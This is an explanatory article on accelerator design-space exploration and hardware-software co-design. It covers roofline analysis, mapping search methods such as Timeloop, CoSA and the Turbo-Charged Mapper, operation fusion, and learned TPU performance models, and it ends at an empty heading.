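# Machine-learning search over AI accelerator designs and hardware-software co-design

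## What an AI accelerator is and what can be searched

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for neural-network calculations. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are the best-known examples. Designing one involves many choices, including how many arithmetic units the chip has, how large its memories are, how fast data travel between them, and in what order the software runs each calculation. Design-space exploration uses an algorithm to make some of these choices. The algorithm proposes configurations, estimates how well each would perform, and uses the results to propose better ones. When it also chooses the software or the neural network, engineers call this hardware-software co-design.

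### Why matrix multiplication dominates

A typical neural network layer turns one list of numbers into another, where each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. With D inputs and F outputs, the weights form a D-by-F matrix, and computing the layer means multiplying a vector by that matrix. If N such lists are processed together (one for each word of a text, say), the vector becomes a matrix too, and the product takes about 2NDF operations, half of them multiplications and half additions.

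The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, consists mostly of matrix products. Even attention, the step in which each token (a word or piece of a word) uses information from the tokens before it, consists of matrix products and a normalisation. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) sorts a transformer's operations into three groups: matrix products, normalisations, and functions that act on one number at a time.

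The last two groups involve very little arithmetic but take a disproportionate share of the running time. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) found that matrix products and their close relatives made up 99.80% of the arithmetic in one layer of BERT, an early transformer, but only 61% of the running time. Most of the other operations read a number from memory, do very little arithmetic on it, and write it back. An accelerator therefore needs good ways of moving data as much as it needs arithmetic units.

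### The parts of an accelerator

The smallest repeated unit is the processing element. In the simplest designs it is one multiply-add circuit with a few registers, but some put a row or block of multipliers into each element.

Many accelerators, including TPUs, arrange multiply-add units in a systolic array, a grid through which operands flow from neighbour to neighbour. The chip first loads a block of weights into the grid, one per cell. Inputs then stream in from one side. In each clock cycle, every cell multiplies its weight by the passing input, adds the partial sum from the cell above, and sends the new sum down. Finished results leave the grid at the bottom. This arrangement reduces memory traffic. A 128-by-128 array performs 16,384 multiply-adds per cycle but needs only 128 new inputs.

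A vector unit next to the array handles normalisations and functions applied to one number at a time. It is far slower than the array. On Google's TPU v3, the softmax function inside attention runs at less than 1% of the chip's peak rate, according to Zhang, Huda and colleagues (2022) in *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain-Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators*.

Both units read from a scratchpad, a fast on-chip memory whose contents the software controls. It typically holds tens of megabytes. A large model's weights are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies beside the compute die that hold tens or hundreds of gigabytes. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, puts the bandwidth between scratchpad and array at about 22 times that of HBM. Large models also need links between chips, because their weights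 do not fit on one chip, and these links are slower than HBM. On a TPU v5p, the links along one axis of the network carry about 100 GB/s, roughly a twenty-fifth of the chip's HBM bandwidth.

Moving data farther takes more energy as well as more time. In *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Patel and Singh (2026) report that fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for a floating-point operation. These are order-of-magnitude figures for an old manufacturing process, but they find that the gap has not narrowed as fast as logic has improved.

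GPUs contain broadly the same ingredients, spread over many smaller cores.

### The roofline model, prefill and decode

Two limits bound the speed of any operation on such a chip. The arithmetic units can perform at most C operations a second, and the memory can deliver at most B bytes a second. If an operation does I calculations for every byte it moves (its arithmetic intensity), then the memory can keep up with at most B × I calculations a second. The roofline model takes the lower of the two:

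attainable speed = min(C, B × I)

The graph of this bound against I rises in a straight line to a corner, or ridge, at I = C/B and is flat after that. Operations with a lower I are memory-bound and don't benefit from extra arithmetic units, while those with a higher I are compute-bound and don't benefit from extra bandwidth.

A chip with a peak of 1,000 TFLOP/s (10¹⁵ floating-point operations a second) and 4 TB/s of HBM bandwidth has its ridge at 250 operations per byte. Suppose it runs a language model with 70 billion one-byte (8-bit) weights. To produce one token for one user, the chip must read every weight once and use it for one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 operations per byte. Reading the 70 GB takes 17.5 milliseconds, while the 140 billion operations would take 0.14 milliseconds on their own. The chip therefore reaches 8 TFLOP/s, or 0.8% of its peak, and better programming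 of the same calculation cannot raise that figure.

Serving several users at once can raise the intensity, because the chip reads the weights once for the whole batch. A batch of b requests has an intensity of 2b operations per byte, which reaches the ridge at b = 125. Each step takes 17.5 milliseconds until the batch reaches that size, after which the chip becomes compute-bound. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* does nearly the same calculation for a real chip, the TPU v5e, and gets a batch of 120. With 16-bit weights, each byte supports half as many operations, so the batch has to be twice as large to reach the ridge.

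The calculation above describes decode, the phase of language-model inference in which the chip produces the answer token by token. Each new token depends on the previous one, so the chip can't process several steps of a single request together. Decode follows prefill, in which the chip reads the prompt. The whole prompt is available from the start, so all its tokens can pass through the weights together, and a prompt of 2,000 tokens has an intensity near 4,000 in the layers that hold the weights. The same model therefore puts two very different loads on the hardware. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, describe prefill as often compute-bound and decode as memory-bound, and note that the two often run on different servers.

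The figure of 125 is optimistic because it counts only the weights. During decode, the chip must also reread each request's key-value cache, the stored attention data for all its earlier tokens, for every new token. Users do not share caches, so batching does not raise the intensity of attention, and Patel and Singh conclude that attention in decode stays memory-bound at any batch size. By their figures, a 70-billion-weight Llama model (an open-weight model from Meta) needs 1.3 GB of cache, in 16-bit numbers, for a text of about 4,000 tokens. A batch of 125 such texts needs more than 160 GB, over twice the size of the weights in the example. Each step would then take nearly 60 milliseconds instead of 17.5, and the arithmetic would take up less than a third of that time.

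The ridge has also been moving to the right, because arithmetic has improved faster than memory. Zhang and colleagues put it at 137 operations per byte on the TPU v3 and 208 on Nvidia's A100, and it is close to 300 on the later H100. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. An operation with a fixed intensity can therefore be compute-bound on one generation and memory-bound on the next.

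### The layers at which designers choose

Everything so far is adjustable, but different people usually adjust it, and at different times.

| Layer | Typical choices | Can it change once the chip exists? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | number and width of layers, type of attention or convolution | yes, usually with retraining |
| Number format | bits per weight and per intermediate result | yes, among the formats the chip supports |
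| Division across chips | which chip holds which layers or slices of layers | yes |
| Mapping | loop order, tile sizes, what runs in parallel where | yes |
| Microarchitecture | number and size of arrays, scratchpad size, clock rate, HBM bandwidth | no, apart from small adjustments such as clock rate |
| Circuits | arrangement of gates in each adder and multiplier | no |

Choosing layer by layer keeps each problem small, but it can miss the best design. Image-recognition networks are a clear example. An ordinary convolution combines all the channels of an image at once. A depthwise convolution filters each channel separately and, together with a step that mixes the channels, does a similar job with eight to nine times less arithmetic and slightly lower accuracy. A network designer who counts operations would choose the depthwise version. But with a 3-by-3 filter, each output is a sum of only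 nine products, so a 128-by-128 systolic array uses at most 9 of the 128 positions along one side. Zhang and colleagues profiled EfficientNet-B7, a Google image classifier that relies on depthwise convolutions, on a TPU v3. These convolutions made up 5% of the arithmetic but 65% of the running time, and the network as a whole reached 14.8% of the chip's peak.

Both choices are reasonable, since large arrays are efficient for most networks and depthwise convolutions save arithmetic. Smaller arrays could fix the mismatch, as could putting ordinary convolutions back into some of the layers, but the value of changing either the hardware or the network depends on the design of the other. Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Rethinking Co-design of Neural Architectures and Hardware Accelerators*, using a simulated accelerator for phones and similar devices. Searching for a chip first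 and then for a network to suit it did much worse than searching for both together with the same number of trials. Doubling the trials helped, but the outcome still varied considerably with the starting network.

### The search problem

Let θ stand for one complete configuration, S for the finite set of configurations on offer, W for the workload (the network and its inputs), and D for the deployment setting, such as the number of chips. The problem is then:

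minimise L(θ; W, D) over all θ in S, subject to power(θ) ≤ P, area(θ) ≤ A and memory(θ; W, D) ≤ M

Here L is latency, energy, or a combination such as their product, and P, A and M are the limits on power, chip area and memory. *Mechanistic Critics for Sample-Efficient NPU Design-Space Exploration* (He, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses this form with latency as L. Zhang and colleagues add the condition that every layer of the network must have at least one valid mapping on the chip. A designer with several goals and no agreed way to weigh them looks instead for the Pareto frontier, the set of designs for which no measure can be improved without making another worse.

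Zhang and colleagues' chip template has 16 parameters, most of them restricted to powers of two, and still allows about 10¹³ chips. At one simulation a second, trying them all would take more than 300,000 years. Mapping has even more options, which can exceed 10²⁰ for a single layer. Zhang and colleagues multiply the options for all the layers of a moderately sized network by those for the chip and the compiler, and get up to 10²³⁰⁰ combinations.

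Many of the designs in this space are unusable. Zhou and colleagues' search produced chips that their compiler could not support and networks too large for the chips they were paired with. Such failures leave gaps among the working designs, so a small change to a good design can produce one that does not run.

Evaluating each design is another difficulty. A cycle-accurate simulator, which models the chip cycle by cycle, is slow. Analytical formulas are fast but less exact. *ArchGym* (Krishnan, Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) notes that the licence for a commercial simulator may also cap the number of runs.

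The parameters also interact, so they can't be tuned one at a time. Doubling the arithmetic units of the chip in the roofline example would move its ridge from 250 to 500 without speeding up decode for a single user. He and colleagues give a less obvious case, in which lowering a chip's clock rate makes it faster because this frees enough power to run more units in parallel. Because of such interactions, a search that proceeds in stages can get stuck with a poor early choice. Krestinskaya, Fouda and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Hardware-Workload Co-Optimization for In-Memory Computing Accelerators*, simulated chips that compute inside their memory arrays and compared a joint search with one that fixed the circuits first and the architecture afterwards. In one experiment, the staged search settled early on array sizes that were excellent for one of four networks but poor for the other three,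 and the later stages could not undo that choice.

### Families of search methods

Researchers have tried most of the standard optimisation methods on this problem.

- Random search draws configurations blindly and keeps the best. It is the usual baseline.
- Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far, including its own uncertainty, and picks the next design where the model expects either a gain or useful information. In its standard form, the cost of the fitting grows with the cube of the number of samples.
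- Evolutionary search keeps a population of designs, recombines and mutates the better ones, and drops the rest.
- Reinforcement learning trains a policy, usually a neural network, to pick parameters that earn a high reward from the simulator. It tends to need many samples.
- Gradient methods replace the simulator with a smooth, differentiable approximation and follow its slope towards better designs. The result then has to be rounded to values that a real chip can have.
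- Integer programming writes part of the problem as linear equations and inequalities over whole numbers, which a solver can settle exactly. It suits sub-problems such as deciding which data stay on the chip.
- Language-model agents read the task description and the simulator's output, form a hypothesis about the bottleneck, edit the configuration and run the simulator again. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDSE*, built their agent around a loop of this kind.

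The first four treat the simulator as a black box that returns a score. This makes them easy to apply to any chip, but they use simulations to find things an engineer would know from the roofline. Much of the research tries to build that knowledge into the search.

### From architecture to deployment

Architects first choose a chip's microarchitecture and test it on simulators, because there is no hardware yet. Engineers then write the design at register-transfer level (RTL), a code description of what every register and logic block does in each clock cycle, and test that code extensively. Synthesis software translates the RTL into logic gates. During layout, other tools assign each gate a position on the silicon and route the wires between gates. After final checks on timing, power and manufacturing rules, the company sends the finished design to the factory, a step called tape-out. Months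 later the first chips come back, and engineers test them, adapt the software and install the chips in data centres or devices.

The stages up to tape-out alone can take well over a year. Zhang and colleagues cite Simba, a research chip that took five to ten engineers 20 months from architecture to tape-out, and Tesla's self-driving car chip, which took 100 engineers 14 months.

Most of the search covered here takes place at the architecture stage, before anyone has written RTL. Trying a different array size at that stage takes one more simulation, while after tape-out it requires a new chip. The search for better arithmetic circuits comes somewhat later, between RTL and layout. Mapping and division across chips are done in software, so engineers can redo them whenever a new network arrives, for as long as the chip is in use. The array size can't be changed on a finished chip, so designers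 have to guess which networks their customers will be running several years later.

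## Mapping a layer onto a given chip

Even on a finished chip, software can run the same layer in many ways. It has to decide which pieces of the matrices to load into the scratchpad, in what order to process them, and which processing elements do what. This plan is the layer's mapping, and a program that searches for a good one is a mapper. In *CoSA*, Huang, Kang and colleagues (2021) sampled 40,000 valid mappings of one layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on a simulated accelerator. The fastest ran 7.2 times as fast as the slowest.

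### Tiling, loop order and parallelism

Multiplying a matrix of inputs A by a matrix of weights B to get the outputs Z takes three nested loops:

```
for m in 0 ... M-1:
  for n in 0 ... N-1:
    for k in 0 ... K-1:
      Z[m,n] += A[m,k] * B[k,n]
```

A chip that kept only one running sum at a time would fetch two elements for every multiply-add. Multiplying two 1024-by-1024 matrices would then take 2.1 billion fetches, although the two matrices together contain only 2.1 million elements.

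Tiling avoids most of this. The mapper cuts the output into T-by-T tiles, and the chip finishes one tile before it starts the next. Each tile needs T rows of A and T columns of B, which is 2 × 1024 × T elements, and there are (1024/T)² tiles. So:

input traffic = 2 × 1024 × T × (1024/T)² = 2 × 1024³ / T elements

That comes to about 67 million elements at T = 32 and 8.4 million at T = 256. The larger tile cuts traffic by a factor of eight but needs 64 times the scratchpad space for running sums, because the chip has to hold T² of them. At four bytes each, the sums take 4 KB at T = 32 and 256 KB at T = 256. The scratchpad also needs room for thin slices of A and B.

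On the chip from the roofline example, tile size decides whether this product is memory-bound. Each element fetched is used in T operations. With one-byte elements and T = 32, the 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth supports only 128 TFLOP/s, or 13% of the chip's peak. Raising T to 256 puts the product roughly at the ridge point.

Loop order determines which data stay on the chip. Suppose the mapper cuts all three matrices into 32-by-32 blocks. If the k loop runs innermost, each output block stays on the chip until it is complete, and the total memory traffic is about 68 million elements, including the finished outputs. If the m loop runs innermost, each block of weights stays on the chip while the input blocks pass through. The chip then reads the weights only once, but it has to write unfinished sums to memory and read them back later, which raises the total to about 101 million. For a layer with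 many weights and few inputs, the second order can produce less traffic than the first. In one such convolution, Huang and colleagues got a 1.7-fold speed-up by changing only the loop order, and the orders that favoured weight reuse performed best.

The third choice is which loops to run in parallel, also known as spatial unrolling. Processing elements that take different values of m all need the same weights, so one read can serve all of them. If they take different values of k instead, each holds part of the same sum, and the chip has to add the parts together. On a simulated chip with 16 processing elements, Huang and colleagues found a 4.3-fold gap between the best and worst ways of dividing one layer. The best way divided the layer in two by output position, in four by input channel and in two by output channel.

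### Dataflows

Engineers name the common dataflows after the data that stays in place. In a weight-stationary dataflow, each processing element holds a weight while inputs and partial sums move past, as in the systolic array described earlier. In an output-stationary dataflow, each element holds a partial sum until it is complete, while inputs and weights move past.

The research chip Eyeriss made the row-stationary pattern for convolutions well known in 2016. Each processing element holds one row of the filter and slides it along one row of the image, producing one row of partial sums. For a 3-by-3 filter, a column of three elements handles the three filter rows and adds their results vertically. Neighbouring columns share the filter rows, and elements along a diagonal share an image row, so every kind of data is reused to some extent. The pattern helps much less with an ordinary matrix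 product, which has no sliding window.

A single mapping can combine several patterns, because each memory level has its own loops. A TPU-like chip can keep weights in place inside the array while its scratchpad keeps outputs in place, but the array's wiring fixes the first of these patterns. *A Formalism of DNN Accelerator Flexibility* (2022) points out that such built-in restrictions can limit the available mappings more than memory sizes do.

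### Counting the mappings

A small matrix multiplication with all three dimensions equal to 1024 has about 5 billion possible mappings onto a chip with three memory levels and an array of processing elements. Each dimension is a product of ten twos, and each two can be assigned to one of the memory levels or to the array. This gives 286 ways of splitting one dimension and about 23 million ways of splitting all three. The loops at each memory level can run in six orders, which multiplies the count by 216 over three levels.

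Convolutions have up to seven loops, and real chips offer further choices, such as how much of each memory to give to each matrix. *Mind Mappings* (Hegde, Tsai and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of possible mappings for one ResNet layer at about 10²⁵. *The Turbo-Charged Mapper* (Gilbert, Sze and colleagues, 2026) gives about 10³⁷ for one attention step of a GPT-3 model on a TPU-like chip. Many candidate mappings can't run because their tiles don't fit in memory. When Huang and colleagues drew 20,000 mappings at random, five were valid. Layers of different shapes favour different mappings, so the search has to be repeated for each new shape.

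### Formulas and random sampling

Software controls every data transfer into and out of a scratchpad, so a program can calculate the traffic of a mapping without simulating the chip cycle by cycle. For each matrix and each memory, the program multiplies the size of the tile by the number of times the chip loads that tile. Energy is then the number of accesses times the energy per access, summed over the memories. Applying the roofline model at every level of the chip gives the running time, which is the longest of the arithmetic time and each memory's traffic divided by its bandwidth.

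Timeloop, MAESTRO and ZigZag, published between 2019 and 2021, are widely used evaluators of this kind. They differ mainly in the mappings they can describe. *qGAMMA* (2026) explains that a MAESTRO user writes a mapping as a list of directives: one distributes data over time within a processing element, another distributes data across elements, and a third groups the elements into clusters. ZigZag added uneven mappings, which give each matrix its own tile at each memory level, so a chip can keep a large piece of A and only a small piece of B.

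Timeloop also has its own search. In the version that Huang and colleagues tested, each of 32 threads picks a random tiling, removes loop orders that would make no difference, and tries the rest. It stops after 500 valid mappings in a row without an improvement. On average, the search drew 67 million mappings per layer, about 16,000 of them valid, and took 380 seconds. By Timeloop's own formulas, the mappings it found were about 3.5 times as fast as the best of five random valid mappings. (This ratio and the next follow from the speed-ups that Huang and colleagues report for their own method.) But on a more detailed simulator, which models congestion in the network between processing elements, they were only about 1.3 times as fast.

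### Genetic search and learned gradients

GAMMA, which Sheng-Chun Kao and Tushar Krishna published in 2020, replaces random draws with a genetic algorithm. It encodes a mapping as pairs of genes, one pair for each of the six dimensions of a convolution and another for the parallel dimension. The thesis *Domain-aware Genetic Algorithms for Hardware and Mapping Optimization for Efficient DNN Acceleration* describes separate operators for tile sizes, loop order, parallelism and the shape of the parallel array. Specialised operators are useful because mappings recombine badly. Hegde and colleagues note that a good tiling for one loop order may be a poor one for another. According to *IMPACT* (2026), GAMMA still uses most of its evaluations on offspring that break the chip's limits.

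Hegde and colleagues wanted to guide the search by the slope of the cost instead, but the true cost has no usable slope. If a matrix takes up 1 KB and its share of the buffer is slightly smaller, the chip must start reloading data and the energy jumps. Their Mind Mappings method therefore trains a neural network, known as a surrogate, to approximate the evaluator smoothly. It works in two phases.

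1. Before any search, the program draws 10 million random valid mappings for layers of many shapes and has Timeloop evaluate each one. A nine-layer network learns to predict the results from 62 numbers that describe the layer and the mapping. It predicts twelve quantities, such as the energy each matrix costs at each memory level. Predicting these pieces gave a 33 times lower squared error than predicting the final score directly.
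2. To map a new layer, the program starts from a random valid mapping, computes how the predicted cost changes with each of the mapping's numbers, and takes a step downhill. It rounds the result to the nearest valid mapping and repeats. Every ten steps it considers jumping to a random mapping, so as not to get stuck.

The score was the energy-delay product (energy multiplied by running time), so lower is better. After equal numbers of steps, the scores of simulated annealing (a random search that accepts bad moves less often as it goes on), a genetic algorithm and reinforcement learning were 1.40, 1.76 and 1.29 times that of Mind Mappings. With about a minute of search each, the ratios grew to 3.16, 4.19 and 2.90. The genetic algorithm came from a general-purpose library and was not GAMMA. The minute also excludes Mind Mappings' first phase, which used 10 million evaluations. Hegde and colleagues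 acknowledge that the other methods could have used a surrogate too, which would have sped up their steps. The comparison with equal steps is probably the better guide to what the gradients contribute.

*Demystifying Map Space Exploration for NPUs* (2022) compared Mind Mappings with GAMMA and Timeloop's pruned random search. Mind Mappings made faster early progress than GAMMA on the chip that had supplied its training data, but it did worse when the researchers changed the chip's configuration, because its learned surrogate did not carry over. GAMMA avoids this problem because it has no surrogate to retrain. *DOSA* (2025) avoids it by using formulas written to be smooth, so its search can follow gradients without a learned surrogate. The search also adjusts the hardware.

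### Solving for a mapping in one shot

CoSA, the mapper that Huang and colleagues built, finds a mapping without sampling. It breaks each dimension of the layer into prime factors (28 becomes 2, 2 and 7) and assigns each factor a memory level, a position in the loop order, and either parallel or sequential execution. It represents every possible placement as a variable that is either 0 or 1.

Tile sizes are products of factors, and taking logarithms turns these products into the sums that integer-programming solvers require. For example, a tile of 64 by 32 elements fits in a buffer for 4,096 elements because log₂ 64 + log₂ 32 = 11, which is less than log₂ 4,096 = 12. The solver then minimises a weighted sum of compute steps and data traffic, minus a reward for filling the buffers.

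CoSA took 4.2 seconds per layer, one-ninetieth as long as Timeloop's search. On average, its mappings were 1.5 times as fast as those from Timeloop's search when evaluated with Timeloop's formulas, and 2.5 times as fast on the more detailed simulator. Letting Timeloop evaluate twice as many valid mappings improved its results by only 7.5%. However, the weighted sum is a proxy for running time and the user has to pick its weights, so the mapping that optimizes it may not be the fastest. On a few layers, Timeloop's search did slightly better.

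### Exact search

Gilbert and colleagues' Turbo-Charged Mapper (2026) finds the mapping with the best energy, latency or energy-delay product, as measured by the evaluator itself rather than by a stand-in. It does this by ruling out all other mappings.

The mapper first chooses which pieces of data each memory keeps and which of them stay longest. For the attention step with 10³⁷ mappings, there are only 16 such choices, compared with about 10¹⁵ loop orders and 10²² sets of tile sizes. Once it has fixed one of the 16, most of the remaining options are duplicates or provably inferior. Swapping two neighbouring loops changes nothing if the chip loads no data between them, so the mapper needs to consider only one of the equivalent orders. Some loops make the chip reload a tile it already had, and moving such a loop further in avoids the reloads without taking extra space. The mapper then sets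 tile sizes one loop at a time and drops any partial choice that would be worse than another regardless of later choices. This left about two million mappings to evaluate, which took 17 seconds on one processor thread.

Gilbert and colleagues let older mappers run for up to a thousand times as long as their own. The table shows the energy-delay product of the best mapping each older mapper found, where 1 is the optimum.

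| Mapper | 17 seconds | 3 minutes | 28 minutes | 5 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timeloop, random sampling | 16,444 | 1,126 | 116 | 6.48 |
| Timeloop, restricted to mappings that fill the array | 3.81 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.12 |
| LOMA, the mapper in ZigZag | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| Turbo-Charged Mapper | 1 | finished | finished | finished |

Few engineers would run Timeloop as it was run for the first row, so the large gain there is less relevant in practice. Compared with the second and third rows, the gain is between 12% and 21% after five hours, and larger with less search time.

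Even a gap of that size can mislead a chip designer into building a larger memory to make up for a weak mapper. Gilbert and colleagues varied the size of a chip's main on-chip buffer from 64 KB to 16 MB and scored each version by energy, area and delay. With optimal mappings, the best size was between 512 KB and 1 MB. With restricted Timeloop, which finds valid mappings more easily in a large buffer, the best size appeared to be 16 MB. With LOMA, it appeared to be 4 MB. Both tools had ten times as long to search.

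### Fusion

So far, each layer has run separately, reading its inputs from memory and writing its outputs back. Fusion keeps the results on the chip and passes them directly to the next operation.

Fusion can greatly reduce memory traffic in attention. With 4,096 tokens, one attention head (one of several that a transformer runs in parallel) computes 4,096 × 4,096 scores, normalises them, and multiplies them by another matrix. Without fusion, the chip writes 16.8 million scores to memory and reads them back, then does the same with the normalised scores, moving 67 million elements in total. If the head is 128 numbers wide, its inputs and outputs total only 2.1 million elements. A fused version can process the scores tile by tile without sending them to memory.

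Commercial chips do this to different degrees. *DABench-LLM* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how SambaNova's compiler can run a language model one operation at a time or group operations into fused modules. Cerebras's WSE-2 processor goes further. It holds all the layers at once in its 40 GB of on-chip memory, and each layer passes its results directly to the next.

Fusion leaves less scratchpad space for the tiles, because the intermediate results take up some of it. In the traffic example, halving the space for running sums shrinks T by a factor of √2 and raises the input traffic by 41%. Whether fusion is worthwhile depends on the layers and the length of the text.

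Fusion also makes the search much harder. Without it, a mapper can treat ten operations as separate problems, so a million candidates for each means ten million evaluations. With fusion, neighbouring operations share the scratchpad and their mappings must be compatible in how data passes between them, so the mapper must consider up to 10⁶⁰ combinations. Fusion also adds new kinds of choice. For example, neighbouring tiles in a convolution overlap, and the chip can either keep the shared results or recompute them. *LoopTree* (2024) set out a way to describe such mappings, with formulas for their latency, energy and buffer needs.

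Andrulis, Sze and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Fusiest*, search this larger space exactly. Their mapper first uses the Turbo-Charged Mapper to list good candidates for each operation. It groups them by how they exchange data with neighbouring operations: the tile shape, the memory that holds the tile, and the order in which tiles arrive. Candidates within a group are interchangeable to neighbouring operations, so the mapper can discard any that uses more energy, time and memory than another. It then joins the remaining candidates to those of the next operation and discards again, repeating this through the network. In tests with up to 64 operations, the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of operations.

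The mapper needed about 1.5 CPU hours for one layer of a GPT-3 model. After the same time, SET, an older method based on simulated annealing, was still at about twice the optimal energy-delay product. It was 6% above the optimum after a hundred times as long, and took about 15,000 CPU hours to get within 1%. The SET times are estimates for the group's re-implementation, but the assumptions behind them favour SET.

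The mapper also found better mappings than human designers had. TransFusion, a transformer accelerator with hand-optimised mappings, fuses everything in a layer except two intermediate matrices. On a simulated chip of the same size, Andrulis and colleagues' mapper reduced the energy-delay product by a factor of up to 1.8 compared with TransFusion, with the largest gains on long texts. It fuses the operations with the lowest arithmetic intensity first. It fuses less as the text gets longer, because the intermediate results grow and each weight gets more reuse anyway.

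*AccelForge* (Andrulis, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) combines LoopTree's notation and both exact mappers with models of circuits and memories in one Python framework. It can also evaluate chips that mix different kinds of unit.

### What remains for learned search

For a dense layer on a chip described by simple formulas, there is now little reason to train a network or run an evolutionary search to find a mapping. However, the guarantee covers only mappings whose tiles divide each dimension evenly. A dimension of 197 is prime, so on an array 128 units wide an even split can use only one unit along that side, while an uneven split needs two passes and fills 77% of the positions. Padding the dimension to 198 would help here, but padding does not always work this well. *IMPACT* uses a genetic algorithm to search uneven tilings, and replaces candidates that exceed the chip's limits with nearby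 ones that fit. On a chip that computes inside its memory, it lowered the energy-delay product by 66% compared with Timeloop across five networks.

The optimum also depends on how accurate the formulas are. The chip models that come with the Turbo-Charged Mapper match published figures to within 10%, which is about the size of its lead over restricted Timeloop after five hours. Some chips have no such formulas. *Evolutionary Mapping of Neural Networks to Spatial Accelerators* (2026) uses evolutionary search without analytical estimates for neuromorphic chips such as Intel's Loihi, whose design imitates networks of neurons. Chips that skip zeros are also hard to model, because their speed depends on the data. Once a mapping is chosen, someone still has to turn it into a kernel, the low-level program that runs on the chip. OpenAI has begun to use AI for that step on its own accelerator, Jalapeño.

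Mapping time becomes a problem again when the chip design can also change. At 17 seconds each, mapping a single attention step onto 10,000 candidate chips takes about two days on one thread. Mapping a whole transformer layer with fusion takes 1.5 CPU hours per chip, or 15,000 CPU hours for all 10,000. A model that could predict the result of the best mapping in a few milliseconds would avoid most of that computation, provided its errors were smaller than the differences between the chips.

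## Predicting speed and energy with learned models

A search has to evaluate every chip design it tries, so the time each evaluation takes limits how much of the design space it can cover. Designers have four kinds of evaluator. If the chip exists, they can run a program on it and measure the speed and energy. A detailed simulator follows the chip cycle by cycle or event by event. An analytical model such as Timeloop uses formulas to count calculations and data transfers. A learned performance model, such as the surrogate in Mind Mappings, is trained on past measurements or simulations to predict the result.

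Prediction methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. *Fovea* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares formulas with a detailed simulator for wafer-scale chips, which take up a whole silicon wafer. *Concorde* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to imitate a Google simulator of processor cores. The table combines figures from both papers.

| Evaluator | Example | Time per estimate | Accuracy |
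| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement | one kernel on a real chip | compiling it and running it a few times | exact, apart from noise |
| Detailed simulation | training a language model with 405 billion weights on a wafer-scale chip | 2.78 hours | depends on how well the simulator models the chip |
| Detailed simulation | a million instructions on a processor core | about 37 seconds | as above |
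| Formulas | the same wafer-scale chip | 2.49 seconds | 21% of design pairs in the opposite order from the simulator |
| Learned model | the same million instructions | 0.17 milliseconds, after a one-off analysis of the program | about 2% average error against the simulator |

At these rates, 192 wafer designs take eight minutes with formulas and 22 days with the simulator.

Even a detailed simulator can be badly wrong. *Architecting the Next Generation of Asynchronous, Distributed GPUs for the AI Era* (2026) tested Accel-Sim 1.x, a public cycle-level GPU simulator, against Nvidia's H100. The average error was 36% on scientific programs and 46% on matrix products. The simulator lacks some of the H100's main features, so the researchers had to replace unsupported instructions with similar ones or remove them. A learned model trained on such a simulator would reproduce its errors, however closely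 the model matched the simulator's output.

### Google's learned TPU model

*A Learned Performance Model for Tensor Processing Units* (Kaufman, Phothilimthana and colleagues, 2020) presents a learned model as an alternative to the hand-tuned formulas in XLA, Google's compiler for neural networks. XLA merges a program's operations into fused kernels and then picks a tile size for each. A TPU runs one kernel at a time, so the model only has to predict the running time of each kernel separately, and the program's running time is the sum.

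1. The program represents the kernel as a graph. Each node is an operation, such as a multiplication, and each edge is an array of numbers passing from one operation to the next. The average kernel has 41 nodes.
2. Each node gets a list of numbers, including a learned code for the type of operation, the shape of its output, and the tile size under consideration. The compiler's rough counts of arithmetic and bytes moved go in too.
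3. A graph neural network updates each node's list using the lists of its neighbours, in three layers. This is how a node gets the shapes of its inputs, which are recorded at the nodes that produce them.
4. A second network, either a transformer or an LSTM (which reads a sequence one step at a time), combines the nodes' lists into one list for the whole kernel.
5. A final layer turns that list into a single number.

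How the model is trained determines what its output means. To decide which operations to fuse, the compiler has to compare the total running times of different sets of kernels, so the model must predict actual times. Kaufman and colleagues trained it to minimise the squared error in the logarithm of the time, because kernel times range from a nanosecond to a second.

To choose a tile size, it's enough to put the options for one kernel in the right order. Here the training compares pairs:

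loss = average over pairs of max(0, 1 − (score of slower tile − score of faster tile))

The loss reaches zero once every slower tile scores at least 1 more than every faster one. Scores of 3 and 4 are as good as 300 and 301. In a test with one fixed network, the tiles chosen after training on this loss made programs 6.8% slower than the best tiles did, compared with 17.7% after training on squared error.

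The training data covered 104 programs, with 25 million timings for tile sizes and 208 million for fused kernels. On randomly chosen test programs, the best model's tile choices lost 3.7% in speed, against 6.1% for XLA's formulas, which use rules of thumb for instruction scheduling, register use and stalls. The model's average error in predicting the running times of fused kernels was 4.5%, against 31.1% for the formulas. The second comparison is less fair because XLA's formulas were built to choose tiles, and Kaufman and colleagues had to rescale the formulas' output to get times.

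The result for tiles reversed when the researchers picked test programs unlike the training set. The learned model's choices then ran 6.4% slower than the best possible choices, while the formulas' choices ran 2.3% slower. On one of the six programs, the slowdowns were 16.9% and 1.2%. The learned model still predicted the run times of fused kernels more accurately than the formulas did.

The model was most useful in an autotuner, a program that tries out compiler settings on real hardware. A single program can have up to 2⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ fusion configurations. When the autotuner searched for an hour on an ordinary processor with the learned model, then tested the most promising configurations on a TPU, the resulting programs ran 1.5% faster on average than those found by ten minutes of search on the TPU alone. With the model, one minute of TPU time was enough to match the TPU-only search. The model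 made little difference for tile sizes, where testing its ten best candidates per kernel on hardware gave speeds within 1% to 3% of those from testing the formulas' ten best.

### When a ranking is enough

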